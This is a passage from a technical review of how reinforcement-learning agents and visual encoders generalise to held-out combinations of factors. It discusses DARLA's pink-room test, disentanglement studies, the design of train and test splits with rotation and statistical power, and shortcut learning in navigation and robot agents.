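*Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) examines the codes themselves and finds that the encoders fail too. The researchers again left out squares on the right, and in a dataset of coloured 3D shapes they left out pill shapes in half the colours. The models had separated the factors very well on the training pictures, but their codes for the left-out pictures shifted towards combinations seen in training. Encoders trained directly on the true factor values made similar errors.

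The same models did well when the two factors affected different parts of the picture. One test left out certain pairings of floor colour and wall colour. Another used pictures of objects on a robot arm and left out cylinders and spheres against a salmon background. The encoders placed both kinds of new combination correctly. Montero and colleagues argue that a model can solve these cases by learning which pixels go with which factor. Shape and position are harder because together they determine the same pixels.

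A can in a pink room has most in common with the cylinder against the salmon background, which is favourable for the encoder. The two still differ, because the camera moves in DeepMind Lab. The wall covers a different part of the picture from one moment to the next, and a distant can may be only a few pixels that blend into the wall.

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, ran a much broader comparison of 17 methods and more than 2,000 models. Each network had to report the factors behind a picture. For each factor, the score is

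R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the factor)

A perfect network scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. These are some of the results, multiplied by 100:

| Network | Shapes3D, random test | Shapes3D, new combinations | MPI3D, random test | MPI3D, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 99.9 | 99.6 | 79.4 | −6.2 |
| SlowVAE, another disentangling method | 99.8 | 97.2 | 89.0 | −16.6 |
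| Plain fully connected network | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.0 | 3.5 |
| Convolutional network | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 34.7 |
| DenseNet, a much deeper network | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 44.0 |

Shapes3D contains drawings of an object in a room, and MPI3D contains photographs of objects on a robot arm. That difference does not explain the networks' worse results on MPI3D in the table, because the results hardly changed when Schott and colleagues repeated the test with computer-generated MPI3D pictures.

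The choice of held-out combinations is a more likely reason. On Shapes3D, the training pictures were those in which at least one of floor colour, wall colour, object colour and camera angle had its first value, about 32% of the total. The held-out pictures therefore mostly showed new combinations of colours, with each colour in its own part of the picture. On MPI3D, the training pictures were those with the arm near one end of at least one of its two axes, about 28% of the total. The networks therefore had to handle new pairs of positions on these axes, which jointly determine where everything appears.

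Even the plain fully connected network, which has no mechanism for disentangling, handled the new colour combinations almost perfectly. So an encoder can handle some new combinations of room and object colour without a disentangled code, and the β-VAE failed on MPI3D despite having one.

Shape can be hard to identify in new combinations even when the whole scene is simple. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023), a small network identified an object's shape from a β-VAE's code with 96.3% accuracy, adjusted for chance, on ordinary Shapes3D test pictures. On new pairings of shape and size, its accuracy was 33.0%, and a linear classifier's was 13.7%. Shape and size affect the same pixels, so these results fit the pattern Montero and colleagues describe.

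### When training links the factors

In all these tests, researchers removed combinations from training, which can itself make a network less likely to separate the factors. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) explains this for variational autoencoders. These models are built on the assumption that their units vary independently, so if each factor has its own unit, the model assigns probability to every combination, including those absent from training. It can fit the training pictures better by mixing the factors.

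In the seek-avoid split, a third of the rewarded episodes take place in the pink room and a third use hats and cans. A model with separate, independent units would predict hats and cans in the pink room in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of episodes, but they never occur there. The average loss in fit equals the mutual information between wall colour and object pair, which is about 0.25 bits. This loss pushes the model weakly in the wrong direction, towards mixing the factors. It also suggests that Higgins and colleagues were right to show their vision network every object in both rooms. The proof by Träuble and colleagues applies only loosely to hats and walls, because it assumes factors that vary smoothly.

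Their experiments used 4,260 models. In one set, they linked an object's size to the camera angle so that large objects appeared mainly at large angles. They then scored how hard it was to separate the two factors in the resulting codes, where a higher score means more entanglement:

| Strength of the link | Size and angle | Typical unlinked pair |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
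| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A model with a strong link between size and angle could still rebuild large objects at small angles, a combination it had never seen. Its codes for the training pictures formed a slanted grid, with each unit responding to both factors, and the codes for the new pictures continued that grid. This is one model, chosen because it had separated the other factors well, so it may not be typical. But it shows that an entangled code can extend sensibly to new combinations, and a policy could learn to read such a grid with weighted sums.

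Träuble and colleagues also found two ways to reduce the mixing. Correcting the code with labels for only 100 pictures lowered the strong-link score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of pictures that differed in a single factor worked better and often separated the factors completely. A researcher could produce such pairs for the seek-avoid task without using the held-out combination, by drawing the same arrangement of cakes and balloons once with green walls and once with pink.

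### What a person adds by choosing β

According to Träuble and colleagues, Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that a model can't learn to disentangle factors from unlabelled pictures alone. It also needs a built-in assumption or extra information about which factors to look for.

A small example shows why. Take a code with two independent units, u₁ and u₂, that both follow the standard bell curve, and define two new units:

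v₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and v₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2

The new units are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A decoder that first reverses the mixing draws the same pictures. If u₁ is the wall colour and u₂ the size of an object, v₁ and v₂ each contain some of both. The pictures fit the two codes equally well, so we can't tell from them which code matches the factors a person has in mind.

A β-VAE can separate wall colour from object type without contradicting the theorem. Burgess and colleagues' explanation for why it often does depends on each unit having a single spread, a built-in assumption of the kind the theorem requires. But a model can do well on its training objective without separating the factors, so researchers have to check whether it has separated them.

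For DARLA, Higgins and colleagues did this by eye, relying on people who already knew that rooms and objects were the factors that mattered. That is reasonable for a small experiment but would be hard to repeat where nobody knows the relevant factors.

Visual inspection of variations on training frames can also miss an encoder's failures on new pictures. The encoders in *Lost in Latent Space* had very clean units on familiar pictures but still misplaced new ones in the latent space. Overall scores can mislead too. Träuble and colleagues found that standard disentanglement measures, averaged over all factors, didn't reveal the one entangled pair.

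### Do policies benefit from separate units?

The most direct test with agents comes from Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*. They trained 240 encoders on pictures of a robot finger and a cube, froze them, and used them to train 11,520 policies to reach for the cube or push it to a target. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.)

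The encoders had seen cubes in eight colours, but the policies trained on only four of these and were tested on the other four. This is close to DARLA's setup, where the vision network has seen what the policy hasn't. But the test colours were entirely new to the policies, whereas pink walls, hats and cans all appear somewhere in DARLA's rewarded training.

On the reaching task, policies with more disentangled encoders did slightly better on the new colours by some measures. But more disentangled codes tend to be more informative: a small network can read the cube's position and the other factors from them more accurately. The researchers used this accuracy to predict each policy's success, then subtracted the prediction from the actual success. Disentanglement didn't explain the remaining differences between policies.

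An obvious objection is that nothing in particular pushes an ordinary policy network to take advantage of separate units. They therefore trained all the policies again with a penalty that pushes the weights in the first layer towards zero, which encourages a policy to rely on fewer units. Separate units should make it easier for such a policy to ignore the cube's colour. The penalty improved generalisation overall, but the improvement was not clearly related to disentanglement.

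A defender of the claim could object that if separate units help because they make the factors easier to read, adjusting for informativeness removes the benefit the study was looking for. The tasks may also have been too easy. When Träuble and colleagues replaced the cube with a sphere in colours that had appeared only in the encoder's training data, more than 98.5% of the reaching policies still brought the finger within 5 cm of the target on average, so a better representation could have improved little.

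Another of their measures did predict which policies would generalise. They trained a small network on some cube colours to read the factors from an encoder's code, then tested it on other colours. Encoders that did well on this test tended to produce policies that coped with the same change of colour. Higgins and colleagues' "disentanglement" score for DARLA is very similar, since it measures how well a classifier works on combinations it wasn't trained on. The robot results suggest that such a score can predict transfer even when separate units aren't the cause.

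### What the training data can't settle

The free correction d in the second formula is an example of a general problem. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) prove in *Relational Structural Causal Models* that, without further assumptions, data from some combinations of objects can't determine what will happen in an unseen combination. For any model of the world that fits the data, another fits equally well but gives a different answer for the new case.

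One example involves cars and traffic signals. In every scene observed so far, each car has at most one signal. A car may brake when any of its signals shows "walk" to pedestrians, or when an odd number of them do. The two rules make the same predictions in these scenes. But at a junction where two signals both show "walk" and nobody is crossing, a car brakes with probability 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. More data from single-signal scenes could not show which rule is correct.

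This result still holds when the representation has separate units for each factor. Even if an agent can tell that it is looking at a can and that the walls are pink, its rewards don't determine what a can is worth there. It must also assume that an object's value doesn't depend on the room. Ejaz and Bareinboim express such assumptions as a graph of what affects what, and their graph-based method did better than simpler networks on simulated traffic scenes. In the seek-avoid task, the assumption has to come from the policy network's tendency to learn simple rules.

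Even an agent that knows all the relevant factors can fail if it handles them one at a time. Schwarcz (2026), in *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, studies an artificial world in which hidden variables jointly determine what an agent observes. The agent has to work out the value of one of them. Schwarcz compares an ideal observer, who considers all the variables together, with a naive one who updates a separate belief about each. The cost of the naive approach is

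Factorization Regret = D_KL(B_joint ‖ B_naive)

where each B is an observer's belief about the variable in question.

In an invented example, the edge of a can looks bright against green walls and dark against pink ones, and the edge of a hat does the opposite. The two objects are equally common, as are the two rooms, and the agent can see the wall colour clearly. An observer who combines the edge with the wall colour identifies the object every time, but one who considers the edge alone, averaged over both rooms, stays at 50:50. The second observer's regret is 1 bit, which is all the information needed to identify the object.

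In Schwarcz's experiments, fully trained recurrent networks reached the ideal observer's accuracy, while networks whose internal connections stayed random, with only the output trained, levelled off at the naive observer's accuracy. In a substantial share of episodes, further evidence made the naive observer's answer worse.

In the seek-avoid task, the reward for a can doesn't depend on the walls, but the can's appearance in the camera image might. A perfect encoder would remove this effect and give the policy a "can" signal that doesn't vary with the walls. If the encoder removes only part of the effect, the policy needs information about the walls to interpret the signal, and ignoring the room units would then be a mistake.

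Schwarcz also found that agents could learn from reward how variables interact and apply this to new combinations, but only when the world contained enough variables. Two wall colours and four objects may be too few for the same kind of learning, but this is a guess because the two worlds are so different.

### Rival explanations for DARLA's lead

Separate units could still partly explain DARLA's score. DARLA beat the entangled and autoencoder controls, which had learned from the same frames, with all three learning algorithms. Schott and colleagues also found that disentanglement scores correlated with accuracy across their tests (r = 0.63), though the strength varied by dataset and type of test. When they gave a small network the true factors instead of a learned code, it scored at least 0.99 on every test. A code that stayed perfectly separated on new pictures would therefore have solved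 the problem, but none of their learned codes did so reliably.

More generally, the link between disentanglement and recombining factors remains an open question. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes it as still debated, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) calls it unclear.

A high β may instead help by limiting information. A less detailed code gives the policy fewer accidental features of the training rooms to rely on. The robot study gives this explanation little support, because encoders that rebuilt pictures more accurately tended to produce policies that generalised better to colours the encoder had seen in training. However, the study only tested β from 1 to 4, with a different objective from DARLA's. Pushing the policy's weights towards zero did help, which suggests that the policy may benefit from using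 less information even if the encoder supplies plenty.

Freezing the vision network could also have protected DARLA from overfitting, though the fine-tuned DQN agent did well without freezing. Schott and colleagues took networks already trained on large photo collections and froze all but the last layer. These networks did consistently worse than ones they fine-tuned in full. Their networks had learned from very different pictures, so the result may have little bearing on DARLA, but it shows that freezing doesn't reliably improve generalisation.

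Broader visual exposure is the best-supported explanation for DARLA's lead over the plain agents, since encoders often misplace unseen combinations in the representation. In the robot study, the share of policies that got within 5 cm of the sphere fell from more than 98.5% to almost 70% when the sphere's colours were new to the encoder as well as the policy. Separate units and the amount of information in the code both remain possible explanations for DARLA's lead over the controls that saw the same frames.

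An experiment that needs fairly little compute could distinguish between these two possibilities. Researchers could take DARLA's trained vision network and rotate its code, mixing all the units in the way the earlier example mixed u₁ and u₂. The rotated code would contain the same information, come from the same frames and stay frozen, but single units would no longer match single factors. If new DQN and A3C policies trained on it did as well in the pink room as before, the transfer can't depend on having one unit per factor.

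If the episodic control agent measures similarity by straight-line distance, its transfer does not depend on each factor having its own unit. Rotating the code can mix the factors across units, but it leaves every distance unchanged, so the agent would find the same ten neighbours for each new view and choose the same actions. DARLA's code roughly doubled this agent's score compared with the entangled code, and that improvement must come from where the code places views relative to one another.

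## How do the choices made in a split change what it measures?

An agent's score on held-out combinations depends on the test as well as the agent. Researchers choose what will be new, how many combinations the agent trains on, what it sees of each one, and how to calculate the score. The 2017 split had only two rooms and two pairs of objects, so Higgins and colleagues had little freedom in most of these choices.

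### What is new in the test

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* sorts tests by the kind of factor that varies. Cardinal factors, such as object type, have unordered values, while ordinal factors, such as the number of hats in a room, and continuous factors, such as brightness, have ordered ones. All three can be tested with new combinations of values seen in training (combinatorial interpolation), but only ordered factors can also be tested with values between those seen in training (ordinary interpolation).

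In the survey's example, an agent trains with friction from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. Testing the agent with both at 0.5 measures combinatorial interpolation, and testing it with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 measures extrapolation.

The survey also describes combinatorial interpolation as covering the convex hull of the training conditions, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In its example, however, the hull is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, so the test with both at 0.5 falls outside it. The earlier definition, new combinations of known values, is safer and works for hats and wall colours, which have no order.

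The seek-avoid split is structured like the friction example. One training combination differs from the green room with cakes and balloons only in the room, and another differs only in the objects, but none differs in both. According to the survey, this makes every kind of generalisation harder, because the agent never sees the two factors vary together.

In the survey's expected order of difficulty, interpolation on an ordered factor is easiest, followed by new combinations of cardinal values, then extrapolation on an ordered factor. New cardinal values, such as an object type the agent has never seen, are hardest. This order is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and a small change of a harder kind could easily be milder than a large change of an easier kind.

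**New values.** *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee et al., 2019) tested agents in DeepMind Lab mazes with new wall and floor styles but the same map as in training. Agents had 90 seconds to find a goal object as often as they could, earning 10 points each time. Those trained with PPO, the standard method mentioned earlier, scored 352.5 in their training style.

| Training | Styles seen in training | Score in new styles |
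|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 55.4 ± 33.2 |
| PPO | 16 | 218.3 ± 99.2 |
| PPO with network randomisation | 1 | 358.2 ± 81.5 |

When trained in one style, the plain agent kept about 16% of its score in new styles, although the route and goal stayed the same. The method in the last row passes each camera picture through a small layer of image filters whose weights change at random throughout training, which scrambles colours and textures but leaves the layout mostly intact. A second term in the training objective pushes the network to respond to the scrambled picture as it does to the original. These agents scored 368.0 in the training style and lost almost nothing in the new ones.

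The mazes test less than the pink room does, because every goal object in them is worth collecting. The agent must recognise a goal object against an unfamiliar background, but it never has to recall which of two objects is good. The filters also recolour the objects, so an agent that told hats from cans mainly by colour might lose that cue.

In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) kept the room and objects the same but changed the reward for each type of object. Their DeepMind Lab room held five TVs, five balls, five hats and five balloons. Whenever the agent picked one up, another of the same type appeared somewhere else. Four numbers, one for each type, define a task. In the task (1, −1, 0, 0), TVs earn a point, balls lose one, and hats and balloons earn nothing.

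Their agent separates what will happen from what it is worth. It estimates the value of an action as

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

where w lists the points for each type of object and ψ(s, a) lists how many of each the agent expects to collect if it takes action a and then follows a given policy, with later pickups counting for less. Say turning left leads to 2 hats and 0.5 balloons, and turning right leads to 0.5 hats and 1.5 balloons. If hats earn a point and balloons lose one, left is worth 1.5 and right −1. If the values are reversed, left is worth −1.5 and right 1, and the agent can switch without relearning how to move. It keeps several policies from training and takes the action that looks best under any of them.

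In practice, Barreto and colleagues used the rewards of the training tasks instead of a hand-made list of object types. On a scale of many millions of steps, their agent reached good policies on new tasks almost immediately. It also handled penalties, although its training had included only positive rewards.

The agent has to estimate w from the rewards it receives during the test, because nothing in the picture shows that hats have become valuable. This is therefore not zero-shot transfer. The test also favours nearly the opposite behaviour from the pink room, where an agent should keep what it learned about cans when the scenery changes. In Barreto and colleagues' room, an agent that keeps its old values will fail, so a slow learner with fixed habits could do well in the pink room and badly in this one.

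With most of DeepMind's memory levels, researchers can train an agent once and test it on both interpolation and extrapolation, so a difference between the two scores can't come from a difference in training. The seek-avoid level doesn't have both tests. A third version with, say, orange walls would show whether an agent that handles the pink room can also handle a colour it has never seen.

### How many combinations the agent sees

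The split can be drawn as a grid with m rooms as rows and n pairs of objects as columns. Each training cell covers one room and one pair, so an agent needs at least the larger of m and n cells to see every room and every pair. In a two-by-two grid, two cells on a diagonal are enough.

A training set can include every room and every object without separating their effects. Suppose an agent sees only hats and cans in the green room and only cakes and balloons in the pink one, and estimates value by adding a room part to an object part. It could assign +2 to pink walls and lower the values of balloons and cakes by 2 to compensate. It would still earn full reward in training, but in the pink room it would value a can at 3 instead of 1 and a hat at 1 instead of -1, so it would collect both.

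To rule this out, the training cells have to link all the rooms and pairs in one chain, where neighbouring cells share a room or a pair. For m rooms and n pairs, this takes at least m + n − 1 cells.

| Grid | All cells | Needed to show every value | Needed to link them all | Most cells left for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
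| 6 × 6 | 36 | 6 | 11 | 25 |

The 2017 split has exactly the three training cells it needs, but that leaves only one test cell. Its results therefore describe one combination of room and objects, however many episodes the researchers run.

Lee and colleagues ran an image experiment that shows how poorly a network can generalise from two diagonal cells. They trained a network on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. Its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 40.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because it relied on brightness, which had predicted the animal perfectly in training. Adding the random filters raised accuracy on the test pictures to 84.4%. The result therefore also depends on the training method, but with standard training, little in this split favoured the right cue over brightness.

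Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, varied the number of training cells directly. One of their grids had six types of toy vehicle photographed from six directions. They held out six cells, one in each row and column, and trained convolutional networks (CNNs) on varying numbers of the other 30. Every type and direction appeared equally often, and the total stayed at 70,000 pictures, so a network that saw more combinations saw fewer pictures of each.

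Networks that had seen more combinations did substantially better on the held-out ones and somewhat worse on new pictures of the familiar ones. The same happened with computer-drawn cars and with handwritten digits of different sizes and positions. Accuracy still rose when Madan and colleagues added the views closest to the test views first and the most distant last, which suggests that the gain didn't come simply from including closer views.

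If this carries over to agents, a difference in scores between two methods tested on grids of different sizes may come from the grids rather than the methods. A lower training score also does not always mean a worse agent, because a varied training set is harder to master.

Madan and colleagues also compared a shared network that identified both the vehicle and the direction with two separate networks, one for each task. The shared network did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations, but the separate networks did much better on held-out ones, even with an eighth as many units in total. A shared network has to preserve information about both factors, which may make it harder to ignore either one. An agent whose vision network has to redraw the whole room may have a similar difficulty, although that comparison is speculative.

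They trace the difference to units that respond to one factor and ignore the other. For a unit that prefers a particular vehicle, they calculate

specialisation = √(selectivity × invariance)

Selectivity is (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the unit's average activity for its preferred vehicle and b is its average for other vehicles. Invariance is 1 minus the difference between the unit's highest and lowest activity for the preferred vehicle across directions. In a seek-avoid version, a unit might average 0.9 for cans in the green room, 0.7 for cans in the pink room and 0.2 for other objects. Its selectivity would then be 0.6, its invariance 0.8 and its specialisation about 0.69.

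Specialisation rose along with accuracy on held-out combinations, but more varied training could have raised both independently. Still, the measure takes little compute to apply to an agent's vision network, and it would show whether a "can" unit stops responding to cans against pink walls.

### What the agent experiences

Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a 3D room to find 43 objects on instruction and to lift 31 of them, then asked it to lift the other 12. This split has the same structure as the seek-avoid split, with verbs in place of rooms and more objects. In training, "find" appears with every object, as the green room does, and "lift" appears with only some, as the pink room does. The agent lifted the 12 remaining objects with near-perfect accuracy.

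The agent also put objects that it had only lifted in training on a bed or a tray with over 90% accuracy. It had practised putting with about 20 other objects in that experiment. In the smaller version described earlier, it had practised with only three and scored 63%. The two versions differ in other ways, but the lower score fits the idea that an agent needs many examples before it treats "put" as something it can do to any object.

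A more controlled comparison used negation. The agent stood in a room with two objects and received an instruction such as "find a not box", meaning it should go to the object that wasn't a box. It learned the ordinary instruction for every object but the negated one for only some.

| Objects negated in training | Training accuracy | Accuracy on held-out negations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% | 60 points |
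| 40 | 97% | 60% | 37 points |
| 100 | 91% | 78% | 13 points |

With six objects, the agent did worse than chance because it tended to go to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had taken a shortcut by learning "not a box" as a name for the other objects in its training set. A researcher who had tested only this agent might have concluded that such networks can't learn negation in a general way. The largest set also included a lot of furniture and household appliances, so the variety of objects may have helped as well as the number.

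On this evidence, an agent's failure in the pink room may be due as much to the small number of objects and wall colours as to the agent itself. Success on a large grid also doesn't show that the same agent would cope with a two-by-two grid.

Researchers also choose how many views the agent gets. Hill and colleagues tested two networks on their colour-and-shape task in DeepMind Lab. One saw only a still picture of the two objects and answered "left" or "right", while the other controlled an agent that could walk towards them. The networks were otherwise almost identical and trained on the same instructions. On new pairings of colour and shape, the still-picture network got 80% right and the agent got 100%.

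Distance may explain part of the difference between the still-picture network and the agent, since the network was never shown objects up close and reached only 95% in training. But the network scored 15 points lower on the new pairings than in training, while the agent's score did not drop.

Keeping the agent in a fixed place in its own view also seems to help. Agents in a flat grid did better when the picture moved with them. That change also hid part of the room, so the benefit might have come from having to remember hidden objects. To check this, Hill and colleagues enlarged the moving window until the whole room was always visible. The test score was 64%, against 60% with the small window, so the benefit did not come from hiding part of the room.

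The wrong objects available to the agent affect what a held-out phrase measures, because the phrase tests whether the agent can combine words only if it needs all of them to choose correctly. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, an agent told to pick the pink striped ladder might also find a plain pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush, and picking any of these would reduce its reward. If the hairbrush were the only alternative, "pink" would be enough, and success would not show that the agent had combined the words. The agent in that paper could follow instructions it had never received before, and Hill and colleagues later repeated the colour-and-shape part of the experiment.

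Their version can be compared with the pink room because its ten shapes include hats, cans, cakes and balloons. The ten colours and ten shapes make 100 cells. The agents trained on 96 of them, then scored the 97% mentioned earlier when they had to find objects from the other four, which were red and green hats and red and green ice lollies. This test holds out 4% of its cells, compared with a quarter in the pink room. The colour also belonged to the object rather than the wall behind it, and the instruction named the target each time. Any of these differences could make the test easier, so the 97% doesn't predict how well a seek-avoid agent would do.

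### How to judge the result

The pink room with hats and cans is one of four combinations that Higgins and colleagues could have held out. The result may depend on that choice, because hats may stand out unusually well against pink, or cans may be hard to see there. Holding out each combination in turn would test this. Madan and colleagues noticed that accuracy on vehicle type or direction alone didn't always rise as they added combinations, and attributed this to the random choice of combinations.

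Rotation means repeating the experiment with a different cell held out each time. Besides averaging out lucky and unlucky cells, it gives a fairer generalisation gap. The usual gap compares rooms that may not be equally hard. With rotation, every cell is a training cell for some agents and a test cell for others, so a researcher can calculate

gap for a cell = score of agents trained on it − score of agents that never trained on it

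Both scores come from the same room with the same objects, so the cell's own difficulty cancels out.

Published comparisons often rest on few training runs. Lee and colleagues used three, Hill and colleagues five and Barreto and colleagues ten. If the spreads in the maze table are standard deviations across three runs, network randomisation clearly beats plain PPO with one style. Under the same assumption, the difference of 140 points between network randomisation and PPO with 16 styles is large but could be due to chance. Welch's t-test gives t of about 1.9, and with so few runs it would need to be about 2.8 to reach the usual 5% level.

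For two groups whose agents vary by a standard deviation s, a common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is

N ≈ 16 × s² / d²

where d is the difference the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting. DARLA's scores with A3C had a spread of about 5, and it beat the entangled version by about 4 points. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 25 agents in each group.

More agents don't make up for having only one held-out cell. With K held-out cells and N agents shared equally among them, the uncertainty about performance on new combinations in general is roughly

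standard error = √(σ_cell²/K + σ_agent²/N)

Here σ_cell is how much cells differ and σ_agent is how much agents differ on the same cell. If these are 2 and 3 points, testing forty agents on one cell gives a standard error of 2.1 points, while spreading them over four cells reduces it to 1.1 for the same amount of training.

Researchers must choose many training settings, such as the size of each update and when to stop. If they pick the ones that score best in the held-out room, that room has influenced the agent, even though the agent never trained there. Madan and colleagues chose how long to train by checking when accuracy on the held-out combinations levelled off. They used the same stopping point for all networks on a given dataset, so their comparisons are probably still fair, but the accuracies may be slightly too high.

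*Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* shows learning curves for the best five of 16 randomly chosen settings. This is a reasonable way to show what a design can learn in training, but reporting held-out scores this way would be misleading. If 16 agents differed only by luck, the best five would average about 1.1 standard deviations above the true mean, which is more than 4 points when the standard deviation is 4 points.

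The remedy is to choose settings on a second held-out cell, often called a validation cell, but a two-by-two grid has no room for one. Removing one of the three training cells would either drop a room or a pair from training entirely or leave two diagonal cells with no room or pair in common. Researchers can choose settings by training score, or by eye as Higgins and colleagues did with β, but neither method measures transfer.

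For both Madan and colleagues and Hill and colleagues, changing the number of training combinations moved the training and test scores in opposite directions, so reporting only one score would have hidden the change in the other. The survey notes that a cautious user may prefer an agent with a lower test score if the gap between its training and test scores is much smaller, because its performance in a new place should be closer to what the user has already seen. Reports on a seek-avoid agent should also include separate counts of good and bad pickups.

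### An illustrative four-by-four design

The following hypothetical design uses green, pink, blue and orange rooms and four pairs of objects, with one good and one bad type in each pair. The letters divide the 16 cells into four groups, each with one cell in every row and column.

| | Hats and cans | Cakes and balloons | TVs and balls | Chairs and guitars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Green** | A | B | C | D |
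| **Pink** | D | A | B | C |
| **Blue** | C | D | A | B |
| **Orange** | B | C | D | A |

Researchers would run the experiment in four rounds:

| Round | Train with reward | Choose settings | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C and D | B | A |
| 2 | D and A | C | B |
| 3 | A and B | D | C |
| 4 | B and C | A | D |

Each round has eight training cells, one more than the minimum needed to link four rooms and four pairs. The choice of letters matters because training on A and C would also give eight cells and show every value twice, but would split the grid into two unconnected halves. The green and blue rooms would share hats, cans, TVs and balls, and the pink and orange rooms would share the other objects.

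In each round, the researchers could try five settings with three agents each and keep the setting that does best on the validation cells. They would then train ten new agents with it and run the final test once. They should choose settings separately in each round, because a setting carried over from another round may have been chosen using cells that are now in the test. Four rounds would take 100 agents. At 100 million steps each, enough for PPO to score 9.7 on the public level, the total is 10 billion steps, as many as the longest IMPALA run in 2018.

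Every cell serves as a final test in one round and as a training cell in two, which gives a matched gap for each. Here are invented results for two cells, with a maximum score of 10:

| Cell | Score when trained on | Score when held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink room, cakes and balloons | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Blue room, TVs and balls | 9.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 |

Agents score the same on both cells when these are held out, but the first cell is hard even for agents trained on it, while in the second agents fail to apply what they have learned. A two-by-two split without rotation could not distinguish these cases.

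A weakness of the design is that each room appears with only two of the four pairs in training, so wall colour gives 1 bit of information about which pair is present, compared with about 0.25 bits in 2017. Wall colour still gives no information about whether an object is good. Once the settings are final, the researchers could train another group of agents on 12 cells by adding the validation cells, which would reduce the information about the pair to about 0.42 bits. If they kept the total number of steps the same, as Madan and colleagues did with pictures, they would also learn whether seeing more combinations helps a seek-avoid agent.

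## Do held-out combinations expose shortcuts in household and robot agents?

Tests with held-out combinations have exposed shortcuts in simulated household robots and real robot arms. In some of these tests, success falls from nearly 100% to below 10%. Two factors are usually more strongly correlated in their training sets than in the 2017 split, so a shortcut is easier to learn and works more often during training.

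### Finding a room by its wall colour

In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) trained a simulated robot to find household objects by name. The robot sees through a forward-facing camera and has 500 steps. It succeeds if it stops within about a metre of the object and has it in view.

Every house had a kitchen, a bedroom and a living room, and each room held three of the nine target objects. The fridge, for example, was always in the kitchen. In the 20 training houses, kitchens had red walls, bedrooms had green walls and living rooms had blue walls. The researchers gave all objects of a type the same appearance and removed windows and wall decorations, so that only wall colour would differ between the tests.

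They then repainted the rooms in five new house layouts. A green kitchen, like the pink room with cans, is a new combination of familiar parts. But training covered only three of the nine combinations of room and colour, each with a different room and a different colour. Wall colour therefore identified the target's room exactly, and "go to the red room" worked as well as "go to the kitchen". In the seek-avoid task, by contrast, wall colour carries no information about which objects are good.

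The robot used EmbCLIP, a leading navigation method at the time. EmbCLIP processes images with CLIP, a model trained on captioned web pictures to give a picture and its description similar codes. Repainting only the target's room cut the success rate from 68% to 30%.

That drop shows that the robot relied on wall colour, but not what it did instead, because after this change no room had the colour it had learned to look for. When other tests moved that colour to a different room, success fell further and episodes became shorter. A robot that had learned to find bedrooms by their green walls would enter a green living room, search it and give up. When the learned colour was missing from the house, the robot explored much more before failing. A robot that could no longer see or steer would be unlikely to finish early, so the shorter episodes suggest that the robot could still search competently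 but chose the wrong room by its colour.

Hoftijzer and colleagues tried to weaken the shortcut without repainting any training houses. They used CLIP to encode the phrases "red wall", "green wall" and "blue wall", then shifted the code of each camera picture:

I′ = I + α(Tᵢ − Tⱼ)

Here I is the picture's code, Tᵢ and Tⱼ are the codes of two of the phrases, and α sets the size of the shift. Adding "red wall" and subtracting "green wall" should move the code of a green living room towards that of a red one. The three phrases give six differences, and training picks one at random at each step. Only two of the six subtract the wall's actual colour, so the method may also work by making colour an unreliable cue.

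| Agent | Familiar colours | Target's room repainted | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbCLIP, standard version | 68% | 30% | 56% |
| EmbCLIP, version that allows the shift | 45% | 14% | 69% |
| The same version with the shift | 39% | 30% | 23% |

The shift more than doubled success in repainted houses and lowered it by 6 points in familiar ones, so the gap between them narrowed a lot. But it only brought the weaker version of EmbCLIP level with the standard one, which also scored 30% after repainting, so the best test score did not improve. The method also requires someone to suspect the shortcut and describe it in words, and the researchers tuned α for this particular shortcut.

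### When the camera angle gives away the task

Most robot arms in recent tests run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on web images and text, then train it to copy recorded demonstrations. This training uses no reward, so researchers report how often the robot completes the task.

A policy can copy demonstrations fairly well without using the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy that received only pictures reached a training error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for one that also received instructions. The picture-only policy then had close to 0% success in a simulator that looked different from the training scenes. The new look and the missing instruction could both have contributed to that failure.

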